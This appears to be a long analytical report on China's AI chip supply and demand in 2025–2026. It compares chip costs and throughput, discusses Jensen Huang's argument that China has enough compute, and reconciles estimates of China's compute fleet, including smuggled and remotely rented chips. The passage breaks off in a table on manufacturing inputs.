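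But if those 3 million chips were 90 percent of the market, buyers would get only 3.3 million in total, down from 4 million in 2025, even with record domestic production. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes the gap between demand and supply as still widening.

### What a dollar buys

An obvious objection to counting in dollars is that a dollar of Chinese chips may provide less compute than a dollar of Nvidia's. Chan and colleagues give both the price of each chip in China and an estimate of how many tokens per second it can produce when running the DeepSeek R1 model. Dividing one by the other gives the output for each $1,000 spent:

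| Chip | Price in China | Tokens per second | Tokens per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | $30,000 | 5,899 | 197 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | $8,571 | 1,464 | 171 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $10,000 | 1,536 | 154 |
| Cambricon MLU690 | $17,143 | 2,063 | 120 |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,143 | 1,033 | 85 |

On these figures, a company that spends its H200 budget on 910Cs instead gets about 22 percent less output, but more than it would get from H20s.

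The estimates are rough. Chan and colleagues adjusted their model to match a result Nvidia published for the H200, and Nvidia had probably tuned its software carefully for that test. Their low figure for the H20 is also hard to reconcile with the Institute for Progress's finding that the H20 runs models faster than an H100.

Huawei even offers more than twice as much peak arithmetic speed per dollar. At 16-bit precision, a $10,000 910C can do 800 trillion operations per second and a $30,000 H200 can do 989 trillion. Chan and colleagues list double that speed for the H200, but the higher number applies only to models in which half the parameters are zero. Huawei's weaker software and the 910C's poorer results in practice reduce its advantage. The objection is therefore weaker than it sounds when the comparison is with the H200, at least on purchase price. Chinese chips cost more to run, because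 the leading ones are only about a quarter as power-efficient as leading American chips, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Capex to Reach USD547 Billion by 2030* (2026), which summarises a Bernstein report.

The objection is stronger when applied to Nvidia's newest chips, which Chan and colleagues left out because China cannot readily buy them. They mention Nvidia's claim that its GB300 system produces up to 50 times as many tokens per watt as the H200. Even a tenth of that advantage would give the newest chips well over twice the H200's output per dollar at US prices. Leaving them out makes sense in a forecast of what Chinese companies will buy, but less sense in an estimate of what they lack, since some buyers are paying smugglers nearly double the US price for these chips.

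### Demand that spending does not record

Companies budget partly according to the chips they expect to get, so a forecast based on those budgets misses some unmet demand, just as a count of workloads does. Chan and colleagues report signs of such demand. The average price leading Chinese developers charge for model output rose from 12.2 yuan per million tokens in early 2025 to 18.1 yuan a year later. Rental prices for AI chips also rose, as did the price of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that companies also use to run models.

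Chan and colleagues also found that some Chinese chipmakers had begun cutting prices to win customers. China may therefore have a surplus of its weaker chips before it has enough good ones, and a total in dollars would not show this.

Spending can also overstate demand, because the premium that companies pay for smuggled servers adds to the total but buys no extra compute. Bernstein warned in July 2025 that prices may fall as supply catches up. If Chinese companies made all the chips in Bernstein's 2028 forecast but had to sell them for 20 percent less, their output would be worth $73 billion instead of $91 billion. If buyers still wanted to spend $88 billion, the $3 billion surplus would become a $15 billion shortage without any change in the number of chips.

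Chan and colleagues also exclude spending on data centres abroad, because those chips are not part of the Chinese market, but they estimate that it took 40 percent of the big cloud companies' investment in 2025. If the US rules announced in November 2026 make foreign data centres harder to use, some of that demand will move back to China. This shift may have begun. In December the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press cited reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. This will raise Chinese chipmakers' sales, but it will also add buyers for chips that are already scarce.

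Demand is growing faster than the older forecasts allowed. In June, James (2026) reported in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* on a government plan for data centres in which 80 percent of the chips would be Chinese. James doubted that Chinese factories could supply them by the projected date of 2028. In its new report of 7 December, Bernstein forecasts that China's total AI investment will rise from $81 billion in 2025 to $547 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is more than four times the cloud investment Morgan Stanley expects that year, although the two banks may not count the same things.

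If investment grows steadily towards Bernstein's new figure and chips keep their 2025 share of it, Chinese companies will want about $115 billion of chips in 2028. The $91 billion of Chinese supply in Bernstein's earlier forecast would fall $24 billion short of that, in a year when the firm had expected a surplus. Bernstein may have since raised its supply forecast too, because it now expects China's capacity for advanced chips to grow fourteenfold between 2025 and 2030. But Yicai Global reports that the firm still considers the supply of Chinese chips the main limit on the country's AI expansion, ahead of money or electricity.

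## The case that China already has enough compute

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until the company announced his resignation in November 2026, argued that China did not need to wait for new factories because it already had enough compute to build leading AI models. He said this in an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued the other side.

Huang's main point is that AI is "a parallel computing problem". Developers divide the work of training or running a model among many chips, so a country with slower chips can use more of them. This takes more electricity, but China has plenty, and Huang said it also had empty data centres with the power connected. He compared China's 7-nanometre chips to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and said developers had trained most of today's models on Hopper chips. By rated speed, the comparison is fair for Huawei's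 Ascend 910C, which joins two processor dies to reach about 80 percent of an H100's speed.

Huang also thinks chip design and algorithms matter more than manufacturing. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform 50 times better than Hopper, but better transistors alone improved performance by only about 75 percent. When he spoke, Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Huang said Anthropic had trained it on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute that was abundantly available in China. If so, export controls cannot stop Chinese developers from building such a model, and they deprive American companies of a large market.

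Nvidia stood to gain from this conclusion, since Huang was asking for permission to compete in a market where the company's sales had collapsed. His critics have policy commitments too. ChinaTalk favours controls focused on the most powerful chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December analysis from Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, describes Anthropic and many China hawks as wanting the strictest controls. They argue that the United States can slow its own AI development for safety only if China slows down too. That argument fails if China already has enough compute.

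### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best engineering evidence for Huang's view. Twelve racks hold its 384 Ascend 910C chips in groups of eight, and four more racks hold the switches that let the chips work almost like one machine. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that data moves less than 3 percent slower between groups than within a group.

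Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares the system with Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the GB200 NVL72, using figures from SemiAnalysis:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
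| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Electric power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

Each Huawei chip is less than a third as fast as Nvidia's, but Huawei's system uses more than five times as many. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on the system's communication software, lists a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s for each of the 910C's two dies. Multiplying that by the system's 768 dies gives a total of 1,229 TB/s.

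Huawei's lead in arithmetic depends on using 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, Huawei's system reaches about 600 quadrillion operations per second, but the 910C gets no faster with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's rack does, and reaches about 720 quadrillion. Huawei's lead in memory bandwidth is also temporary. ChinaTalk puts Nvidia's next chip, Vera Rubin, at more than 22 TB/s, so 72 of them would have about 1,600 TB/s.

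Peak totals are useful only if software can keep the chips busy. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix's 910C chips and produced 1,943 tokens per second per chip, with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. Output fell to 538 when they lowered the limit to 15 milliseconds. DeepSeek itself averaged 1,850 on Nvidia's H800, a Hopper chip. Most of the researchers worked for Huawei, and they compared a controlled test with DeepSeek's live service, but the result suggests that the 910C can run a large model about as well as a Hopper chip.

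Adding chips to a system adds usable memory bandwidth, because each chip keeps part of the model in its own memory and sends the others only its results. ChinaTalk correctly objects that no network can deliver data as fast as a chip's own memory. A 910C reads 3.2 TB/s from its memory but can send only 0.35 TB/s to other chips in the system. However, the network does not have to carry the whole model, though the chips do spend time communicating.

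In training, linked chips run far below their peak speed, partly because they spend so much time communicating. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on CloudMatrix hardware. At first, communication took up 52 percent of the chips' working time, and the chips achieved only 12 percent of their peak speed. After the team reorganised the work and rewrote much of the low-level software, the chips reached 34 percent. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports 19 percent for a different model trained on 384 chips, with 31 percent of the time lost to communication.

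These results weaken ChinaTalk's claim that the 910C is slightly worse than Nvidia's H20 for training. At 34 percent of peak, a 910C performs about 240 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while the H20's theoretical maximum is 148 trillion. The results also make Huang's claim about Mythos plausible. He did not say how much compute Anthropic had used, but if a model needed 10^26 operations, 100,000 910Cs would finish training it in seven to twelve weeks at the speeds in these two tests. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year. A model needing ten times as many operations would take a million chips to train in the same time.

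The calculation assumes that chips work as efficiently in a cluster of 100,000 as in the tests. To build a cluster that large, a developer would have to connect about 260 CloudMatrix systems, and data moves between systems at a seventh of the speed it moves within one. The *HyperParallel-FSDP* test used chips in a single system, so it did not measure the effect of these slower connections.

### Power and chips

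Huang is largely right about electricity. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the price Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions, CloudMatrix's electricity costs about $155,000 a year more than that of Nvidia racks with equal 16-bit speed. The difference is 4 percent of the price of CloudMatrix's chips, at $10,000 each.

China also has enough data centre capacity to power Huawei's chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that Chinese data centres have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, with another 20 gigawatts scheduled. The 1.5 million chips that Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would need about 2.2 gigawatts if each used as much power as a chip in CloudMatrix.

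But plentiful electricity cannot make up for missing chips. To match Nvidia's expected 2026 output of 23 million H100e, China would need about 29 million 910Cs, roughly 19 times as many as Huawei will make. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Dylan Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) praises the design of Huawei's CloudMatrix system but concludes that China is limited by chips rather than power. It also finds that TSMC had made most of the 910C's processor dies and that the memory came from South Korea. CloudMatrix therefore shows that Huawei can connect chips well, but it doesn't show that China can make enough of them.

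Huang answered doubts about quantity by saying that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips and that China makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, so "millions" can only be right for several years combined. ChinaTalk points out that mainstream chips are mostly the kind found in cars and washing machines, and calculates that one Blackwell does as much arithmetic as 20,000 typical car microcontrollers. The ratio is probably closer to 10,000, because ChinaTalk uses a Blackwell speed twice the 8-bit speed implied by Tom's Hardware's figures, but nobody could train a leading model on microcontrollers at either ratio.

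Abundant power also gives the US government a reason to restrict chips. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that if China has unused electricity and buildings, every chip it imports adds to its compute. In a country short of power, new chips might only replace older ones.

### The idle chips of 2024 and 2025

Huang's description of empty data centres recalls a real surplus of AI computing capacity in 2024. In 2023, Chinese companies rushing to develop their own models paid up to twice Nvidia's official prices for chips. By September 2024, renting an Nvidia chip cost less in China than in the United States. ChinaTalk, summarising reports in the Chinese publications Caijing and TMTPost, cites an estimate that AI data centres offered 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024, of which customers used 560 million. The unused time equalled about 260,000 chips sitting idle for six months.

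Many of the owners were local governments and companies that had bought chips expecting an easy profit. They put the chips in places with few customers, or lacked the skills to connect them and keep them running. Some companies advertised clusters of 10,000 chips that were spread over many sites, with a few hundred or a few thousand at each. Others had 10,000 in one building but divided them among several models. Chinese chips were especially likely to sit idle because developers had to adapt their software to use them.

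Demand for compute had also fallen. Many companies gave up developing their own models in 2024, and the public was not yet using AI enough to occupy the chips those companies no longer needed. Industry experts expected this lull to end by mid-2025.

Demand recovered as people used models more, but not enough to fill all the idle data centres. In July 2026, *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) described shortages of advanced chips while weaker ones were underused. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) attributed the growth in use to coding tools and AI agents. It reported that companies were weighing whether to raise prices to ration scarce compute or lower them to attract customers. In November, an executive at Tencent's financial cloud business said demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global's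 *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

The 260,000 idle chips would not have added much compute even if developers could have used them all. If all were Huawei 910Bs, they would have been equivalent to 73,000 to 104,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers can now use. They would have provided more compute if many were H100s and less if most were H20s.

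ChinaTalk is right that developers cannot simply add scattered chips to a training cluster, but its reply is weaker for running models, which accounts for much of the new demand. A small group of chips can serve users on its own if it has enough memory to hold the model. Any relief from using idle chips would therefore come in running models, not in training larger ones.

### How much compute is enough

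Huang and Dwarkesh Patel disagreed mainly about whether there is a point at which China has enough compute. Huang's position, similar to CSIS's idea of a critical mass, is that once China has enough chips to train a dangerous model, withholding more achieves little. Patel replied that additional compute is useful at any level. Like RAND, he stressed the number of copies of a model a country can run, since a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. More compute also lets a country train a given model sooner. Because Anthropic had reached Mythos's abilities first, it could give American companies time to repair their software before releasing the model.

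Patel's argument is stronger because it does not depend on China being unable to train such a model. Huang said the United States should always have more compute and get the best chips first, which would make little sense if additional compute had no value. Huang's argument does show that a large US lead cannot guarantee that China will lack a particular ability. But it has little bearing on unmet demand, since a country can have enough chips to train one leading model while its companies cannot serve all their customers.

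### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huang also said that controls had "accelerated their chip industry" by leaving Chinese developers no choice but Huawei. He worried most that developers would design leading free models for Huawei's chips first. Users in other countries might then find that those models run best on Huawei hardware and buy it instead of Nvidia's.

Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, partly agreed in testimony to a US House committee in April. He thinks controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. He says the Chinese government made self-sufficiency a priority after the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC and the Biden administration restricted AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

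China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Chan notes that SMIC dates from 2000 and that in 2014 the government set out to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. The growth of Huawei's output since 2022 therefore does not show how much export controls contributed. Patel similarly argued that strong Chinese makers of electric cars and phones emerged even though Tesla and Apple sold freely in China. Huang replied that customers can change cars easily, while developers who have built their software around one company's chips find it hard to switch.

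Comparing parts of the Chinese chip industry that faced different restrictions would give better evidence. If investment in AI chips rose sharply after 2022 while investment in older chips, which faced fewer controls, kept to its earlier trend, the controls would be a likely cause. Researchers could also check whether orders and factory investment rose when Washington blocked a chip and fell when it allowed sales again. The most recent easing is a poor test because Beijing has held back H200s that Washington had approved. Beijing's refusal also suggests that looser US rules would not now end the drive for self-reliance, whether or not the controls started it.

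Such studies would need to separate restrictions on chips from restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Blocking Nvidia gives Huawei more customers and more money to invest, while blocking equipment makes it harder for SMIC to expand. SMIC's factories are nearly full, so Huawei can probably sell every chip it gets even if Nvidia is allowed to compete. Any acceleration from the chip restrictions must therefore come mostly from investment that produces chips years later, or from better software. The software work in *SLAI T-Rex* may be an example, since Chinese engineers would have had less reason to do it if they could buy Nvidia's best chips.

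The acceleration would also have to be large to offset the compute China loses to export controls. If the controls blocked a million H200s a year, Huawei would have to make an additional 1 million H100 equivalents each year to replace them, which is more than its entire expected output in 2026.

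## How much compute Chinese developers have

Nobody publishes a full count of the compute available to Chinese developers, so analysts have to estimate it. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk arrived at its figure of 2.8 million H100e by two methods. Aqib Zakaria counted chips, while Nick Corvino counted workloads and calculated how many chips they would require. They did not compare results until both had finished.

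### Counting chips

Zakaria added up four sources of supply. For each, ChinaTalk gives his 90% interval, the range he thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
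| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

He is most confident about legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. Besides A100s and H20s, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s, a version of the A100 with slower connections. AMD's chips add only about 22,000 H100e. The count leaves out the H200s that Washington approved in December 2025, but these make little difference, because Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November.

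Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Nine smaller companies have together sold almost as many chips, but their average chip is about a sixth as fast as an H100, so they add only 204,000 H100e. The largest is Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, with 470,000 chips (70,500 H100e). Zakaria left out companies that publish no specifications, and some of his sales figures stop in mid-2025, so his total for Chinese-made chips may be slightly low. However, he used rated speeds, which Chinese chips may not reach in practice, and this could make the total too high.

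The smuggled and remote totals are much less certain. Zakaria estimated remote access and the chips smuggled in 2025 with Monte Carlo simulations, which draw each uncertain input at random many times to produce a range of possible totals. He raised his estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news reports that Supermicro executives had plotted to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

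If the intervals for the four parts are right, the interval for the total is too wide. Its ends are the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so the true total could be near 4.8 million only if all four estimates were much too low. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel, and the interval would be roughly 2.3 to 4 million. Some errors should even offset each other. For example, if smugglers move a chip from a Malaysian data centre to China, the remote total falls and the smuggled total rises. But the intervals for remote and smuggled chips are partly guesses, and Zakaria claims confidence in his total only to within an order of magnitude, so the wider interval probably reflects his uncertainty better.

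Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) provides a partial check on Zakaria's total, which is 1.8 million H100e without remote access. It estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. That total also seems to exclude rented chips, because Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and Chinese factories, and adding the smuggled chips gives 1.9 million. However, Zakaria took his Nvidia and Huawei figures largely from Epoch AI, so his total was likely to be similar to Epoch AI's.

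### Counting work

According to ChinaTalk, Corvino first estimated that inference, or running all the AI models and algorithms in use in China, would keep 237,000 H100e in constant use. Businesses that connect their own software to AI models need the most, about 50,000. He based that figure on OpenAI's disclosures about its largest customers, which he estimated needed at least 41,000 H100e. He then made rough allowances for other American AI companies and assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40 percent as much as American ones. Recommendation systems for shopping and video apps add 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial systems add 45,000, the number he trusts least.

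Chips that serve users are not always busy, because companies need spare capacity for peak hours. Corvino assumed that these chips run at 55 percent of capacity on average, so he divided 237,000 by 0.55.

To estimate training compute, he began with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. He raised this by half because he thinks Chinese developers understate their compute, then estimated how many training runs of various sizes China's companies and state laboratories carry out. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 71 V3 runs at the higher figure. He assumed that training chips run for four months of the year at 80 percent of capacity, so each provides 2,336 useful hours a year.

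In the last step, he allowed for chips that are in transit, awaiting installation, held in reserve or idle between training runs. He assumed that only 20 percent of the whole fleet is in use:

inference: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e

training: 298 million hours ÷ 2,336 hours = 128,000 H100e

whole fleet: (431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e

The inference estimate may be much too low. China used 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to the head of the National Data Administration (Fujian provincial government, 2026). Corvino assumed that one H100e can process 800,000 tokens an hour for business customers. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would require 7.3 million H100e, far more than his estimate of the entire fleet.

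His rate for casual users is about 16 times higher. He estimated that 300 million people using 1,000 tokens a day would need only about 1,000 H100e, or one H100e for every 12.5 million tokens an hour. Even at that rate, the official volume would need 467,000 H100e, about twice his figure for all inference. The comparison is rough because many of the official tokens may be input, which chips process much faster than they generate output. But if 467,000 were right, his method would give a fleet of 4.9 million H100e, and the two counts would no longer agree.

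### Why the two counts agree

The agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20 percent assumption largely determines Corvino's answer. He considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million H100e down to 1.9 million. He also thought inference chips might work at 40 to 70 percent of capacity. Combining the extremes gives a range of 1.6 to 7.2 million, which contains Zakaria's whole interval, so the demand count could hardly have contradicted the supply count wherever in that interval the true total lay.

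Corvino also seems to count some idle time twice. He defines the final percentage as the share of China's chips that are working at a given moment. But the 559,000 H100e that he divides by it already includes idle capacity, since inference chips are unused 45 percent of the time and training chips stand idle for eight months of the year. The compute at work averages only 237,000 H100e for inference and 34,000 for training, or 271,000 in all. Dividing that figure by the same percentages gives totals about half as large:

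| Share of fleet in use | Fleet by Corvino's method | Fleet if only working chips count as in use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

His method can still make sense if "in use" means that a company has assigned the chip to a job, even if it is waiting for work. But then only about 10 percent of China's total computing capacity is working at any time.

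Corvino had not seen Zakaria's result, so he did not adjust his assumptions to match it. But the close match is mostly luck, because his figure of 20 percent for the share of chips in use is the midpoint of a wide range he took from conversations and other people's estimates. His calculation is more useful for estimating how fully China uses its chips. If Zakaria's total and Corvino's workloads are both right, about 20 percent of the fleet is in use by Corvino's definition. Zakaria's total then needs separate evidence, because this estimate assumes it is correct.

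### Whether idle chips rule out a shortage

If only a fifth of the fleet is in use, about 2.2 million H100e are not in regular use, two and a half times what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. That seems hard to reconcile with a shortage. Raising use of the existing fleet from 20 to 30 percent would add as much working compute as acquiring another 1.4 million H100e and using 20 percent of them.

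Installation delays can explain only part of this. If China's stock of chips doubled every year and each chip took six months to enter service, about 29 percent of the stock would be waiting at any time, not 80 percent. Even at the worldwide growth rate of 3.3-fold a year reported in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the share would be only 45 percent.

*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, describes a common compromise in which companies train models on rented chips abroad and run them on chips at home. Such a company can be short of chips for training while weaker chips sit idle in China. Location also affects how fully chips are used. In *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”*, 郑 and 牟 praise the cheap electricity in Hohhot, a data centre hub in Inner Mongolia, but say the city still needs to use its computing power more fully and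 schedule work better across regions.

Spare chips also do not automatically reach the companies that need them. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in summer 2026, the company came close to its server limit and stopped accepting new subscribers while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Moonshot must have been using far more than a fifth of its capacity, so average use across the country can be low even while the companies with the most popular models face a severe shortage.

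Even so, 20 percent is probably too low. Customers used about a third of the chip-hours on offer even during the surplus of early 2024, and demand has grown enormously since. The one-third figure excludes chips that were not yet on offer, so it does not directly contradict Corvino. Corvino's workload estimate may also be too low. If inference takes 467,000 H100e, as the official token count implies at his faster rate, about 34 percent of Zakaria's fleet would be in use by Corvino's definition, which would be more consistent with rising rental prices.

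Growing demand could also use up any spare capacity quickly. Corvino calculated how many chips China would need at the end of 2026 if inference grew and training did not. If the share in use stayed at 20 percent, China would need about 5 million H100e for twofold growth, 11 million for fivefold and 22 million for tenfold. He thinks worldwide token use has been growing about fivefold a year. But if China raised the share in use to about half, 4.6 million H100e would be enough for fivefold growth.

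### The total at the end of 2026

The Institute for Progress estimated in October that Chinese developers would have a fleet of that size, 4.6 million H100e, at the end of 2026. *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), a South Korean news article citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes about 24 percent of this compute to remote access and 22 percent to smuggled chips. The remaining 54 percent, about 2.5 million H100e, must be Chinese-made chips and legal imports. Grunewald likewise concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's compute.

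ChinaTalk's count from the spring gives these two sources a similar combined share, 52 percent, but a different split. Its estimate for remote access, 1.0 to 1.1 million H100e, is about the same as Zakaria's, made months earlier. Its estimate for smuggled chips, about 1 million H100e, is more than double his. Some of that difference must come from chips smuggled during 2026, but he may also have missed many earlier ones. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) put the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If all of them used as much power as the chips in Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, there would be about 745,000, equivalent to at least 1.7 million H100e. The true figure is probably lower because many smuggled chips are older models that provide less compute for the same power.

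The two estimates are consistent for Chinese-made chips and legal imports. Zakaria counted 1.37 million H100e from these sources, so reaching 2.5 million would take another 1.1 million during 2026. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100e. Other Chinese companies should ship about 1.5 million chips, each equivalent to a sixth of an H100, which would add roughly 250,000. The 40,000 imported H200s bring the total to nearly 1.2 million. Chinese factories could therefore plausibly account for most of the increase since ChinaTalk's count.

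Before the US government announced its November rule on data centres abroad, the Institute for Progress also projected that the total would reach 8.8 million H100e at the end of 2027 if earlier trends continued. It expected remote access to grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, accounting for more than two-fifths of the total increase. American-designed chips would supply about 65 percent of the total, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on the same research. That leaves about 3.1 million H100e from Chinese-made chips.

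Even in this projection, China's compute grows only 1.9-fold in a year. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, China's share would fall by about two-fifths. Now that the new rule is in force, the 8.8 million figure is best read as what Chinese developers might have had without the rule, not as a forecast.

### The Chinese government's figure

In January 2026, Zhang Yunming, a Chinese vice minister of industry, announced the government's own total for the country's "intelligent computing power", which was 1,590 exaflops in 2025 (China Daily, 2026). That is 1,590,000 petaflops, where one petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second. The China Daily article does not give the precision, but a National Data Administration report in June gave it as 16 bits, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026).

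An H100 can perform 0.989 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, so the conversion is:

1,590,000 ÷ 0.989 = 1.61 million H100e

Using 16-bit speeds instead of the usual 8-bit ones makes little difference, because most of the chips in China, like the H100, work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. But mistaking the official figure for an 8-bit total would give a result of only 0.8 million. The result would also be 0.8 million if data centre operators had reported the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for models in which half the parameters are zero, and the government's reports do not rule this out.

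The official figure of 1.61 million H100e presumably covers only data centres in China, so it should be compared with Zakaria's total without remote access, 1.82 million. If the government also missed all the smuggled chips, the comparable total is 1.37 million. The official figure falls between these two totals. A government tally of data centres and an outside count of chip sales are quite different kinds of evidence, so their agreement supports Zakaria's count better than Corvino's calculation does. But it is not evidence for or against the million H100e that Chinese companies may rent abroad.

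However, the official figure has grown in a suspicious way:

| Date | Official capacity (exaflops) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |

The first figure comes from *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025), a report by CAICT, a government research institute. The last two come from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and Xinhua (2026). Capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, rising by about 810,000 H100e. That increase is nearly as large as the combined capacity of all the Chinese-made chips in Zakaria's count, which companies had sold over several years. New chips alone can hardly explain the increase. Operators may have switched on chips they had bought earlier, or the government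 may have begun counting data centres it had previously missed.

Local figures show similar growth. Beijing added 38,000 petaflops in 2025 to reach 60,000, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). Another China Daily (2026) article reported that Guizhou, a south-western province with many data centres, nearly tripled its capacity to more than 150,000 petaflops. So the national jump is probably not a simple error, though the local and national figures may share flaws.

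The growth in 2026 is easier to explain. Official capacity rose by about 600,000 H100e from January to June. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers should produce about 1.1 million H100e in the whole year, so their output could account for most of the increase. If official capacity rises by the same amount in the second half, it will reach 2.8 million H100e at the end of the year. That would again fall between the Institute for Progress's estimates for the same date, which are 2.5 million without smuggled chips and 3.5 million with them, excluding remote access.

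### Disclosures that would narrow the range

Cloud companies' customer records would improve the estimate most, because remote access has the widest range of uncertainty in Zakaria's count. He asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, but the proposal had not taken effect when he wrote. In August 2026, BIS was mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

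The November rule could produce much better data. It requires a licence for rentals of more compute than about 750 H100s provide, and 정 reports that data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop. If BIS published the total compute in the applications, analysts could replace much of Zakaria's simulation with a count. The count would still miss smaller rentals and the recommendation systems that the rule exempts. Companies that ended their contracts instead of applying might never report how much they had rented out.

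The best new source on Chinese-made chips may be the prospectuses that chipmakers publish when they sell shares to the public, since these can show how many chips a company has shipped. Independent tests of Huawei's chips would also help, because much of the uncertainty about Chinese-made compute comes from converting the chips' speeds into H100e. The Chinese government could make its own figure much more useful by breaking it down by chip model, which would show whether the total includes smuggled chips and whether operators report realistic speeds.

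Researchers can use satellite images to check estimates of China's compute without anyone's cooperation. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) combines such images with public documents and estimates that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment. That would run about 196,000 Ascend 910Cs, or roughly 150,000 H100e, at the power consumption of Huawei's CloudMatrix. Similar estimates for other large sites could set an upper limit on how many chips are running in China, although the images cannot show how many chips are installed or how heavily they are used.

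To learn how heavily China's AI chips are used, analysts would need operators to report the chip-hours they offer and the chip-hours customers use, separately for advanced and weaker chips. If advanced chips were being used near their practical limit while weaker ones sat idle, Chinese developers would need better chips, and a larger total of H100 equivalents (H100e) might do little to relieve the shortage.

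## How many AI chips China can make

Chinese factories probably supplied most of the compute that China added in 2026. Their output depends on whichever part is scarcest. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, needs two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant then has to join them without damaging any. A company with 10 million working dies but only 2 million stacks can make at most 250,000 of these chips, and more dies would not help. The calculation is:

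chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Yield is the share of a factory's output that works. US controls affect every part of this chain, though not equally:

| Input | Main Chinese suppliers | What US controls do |
|---|---|---|
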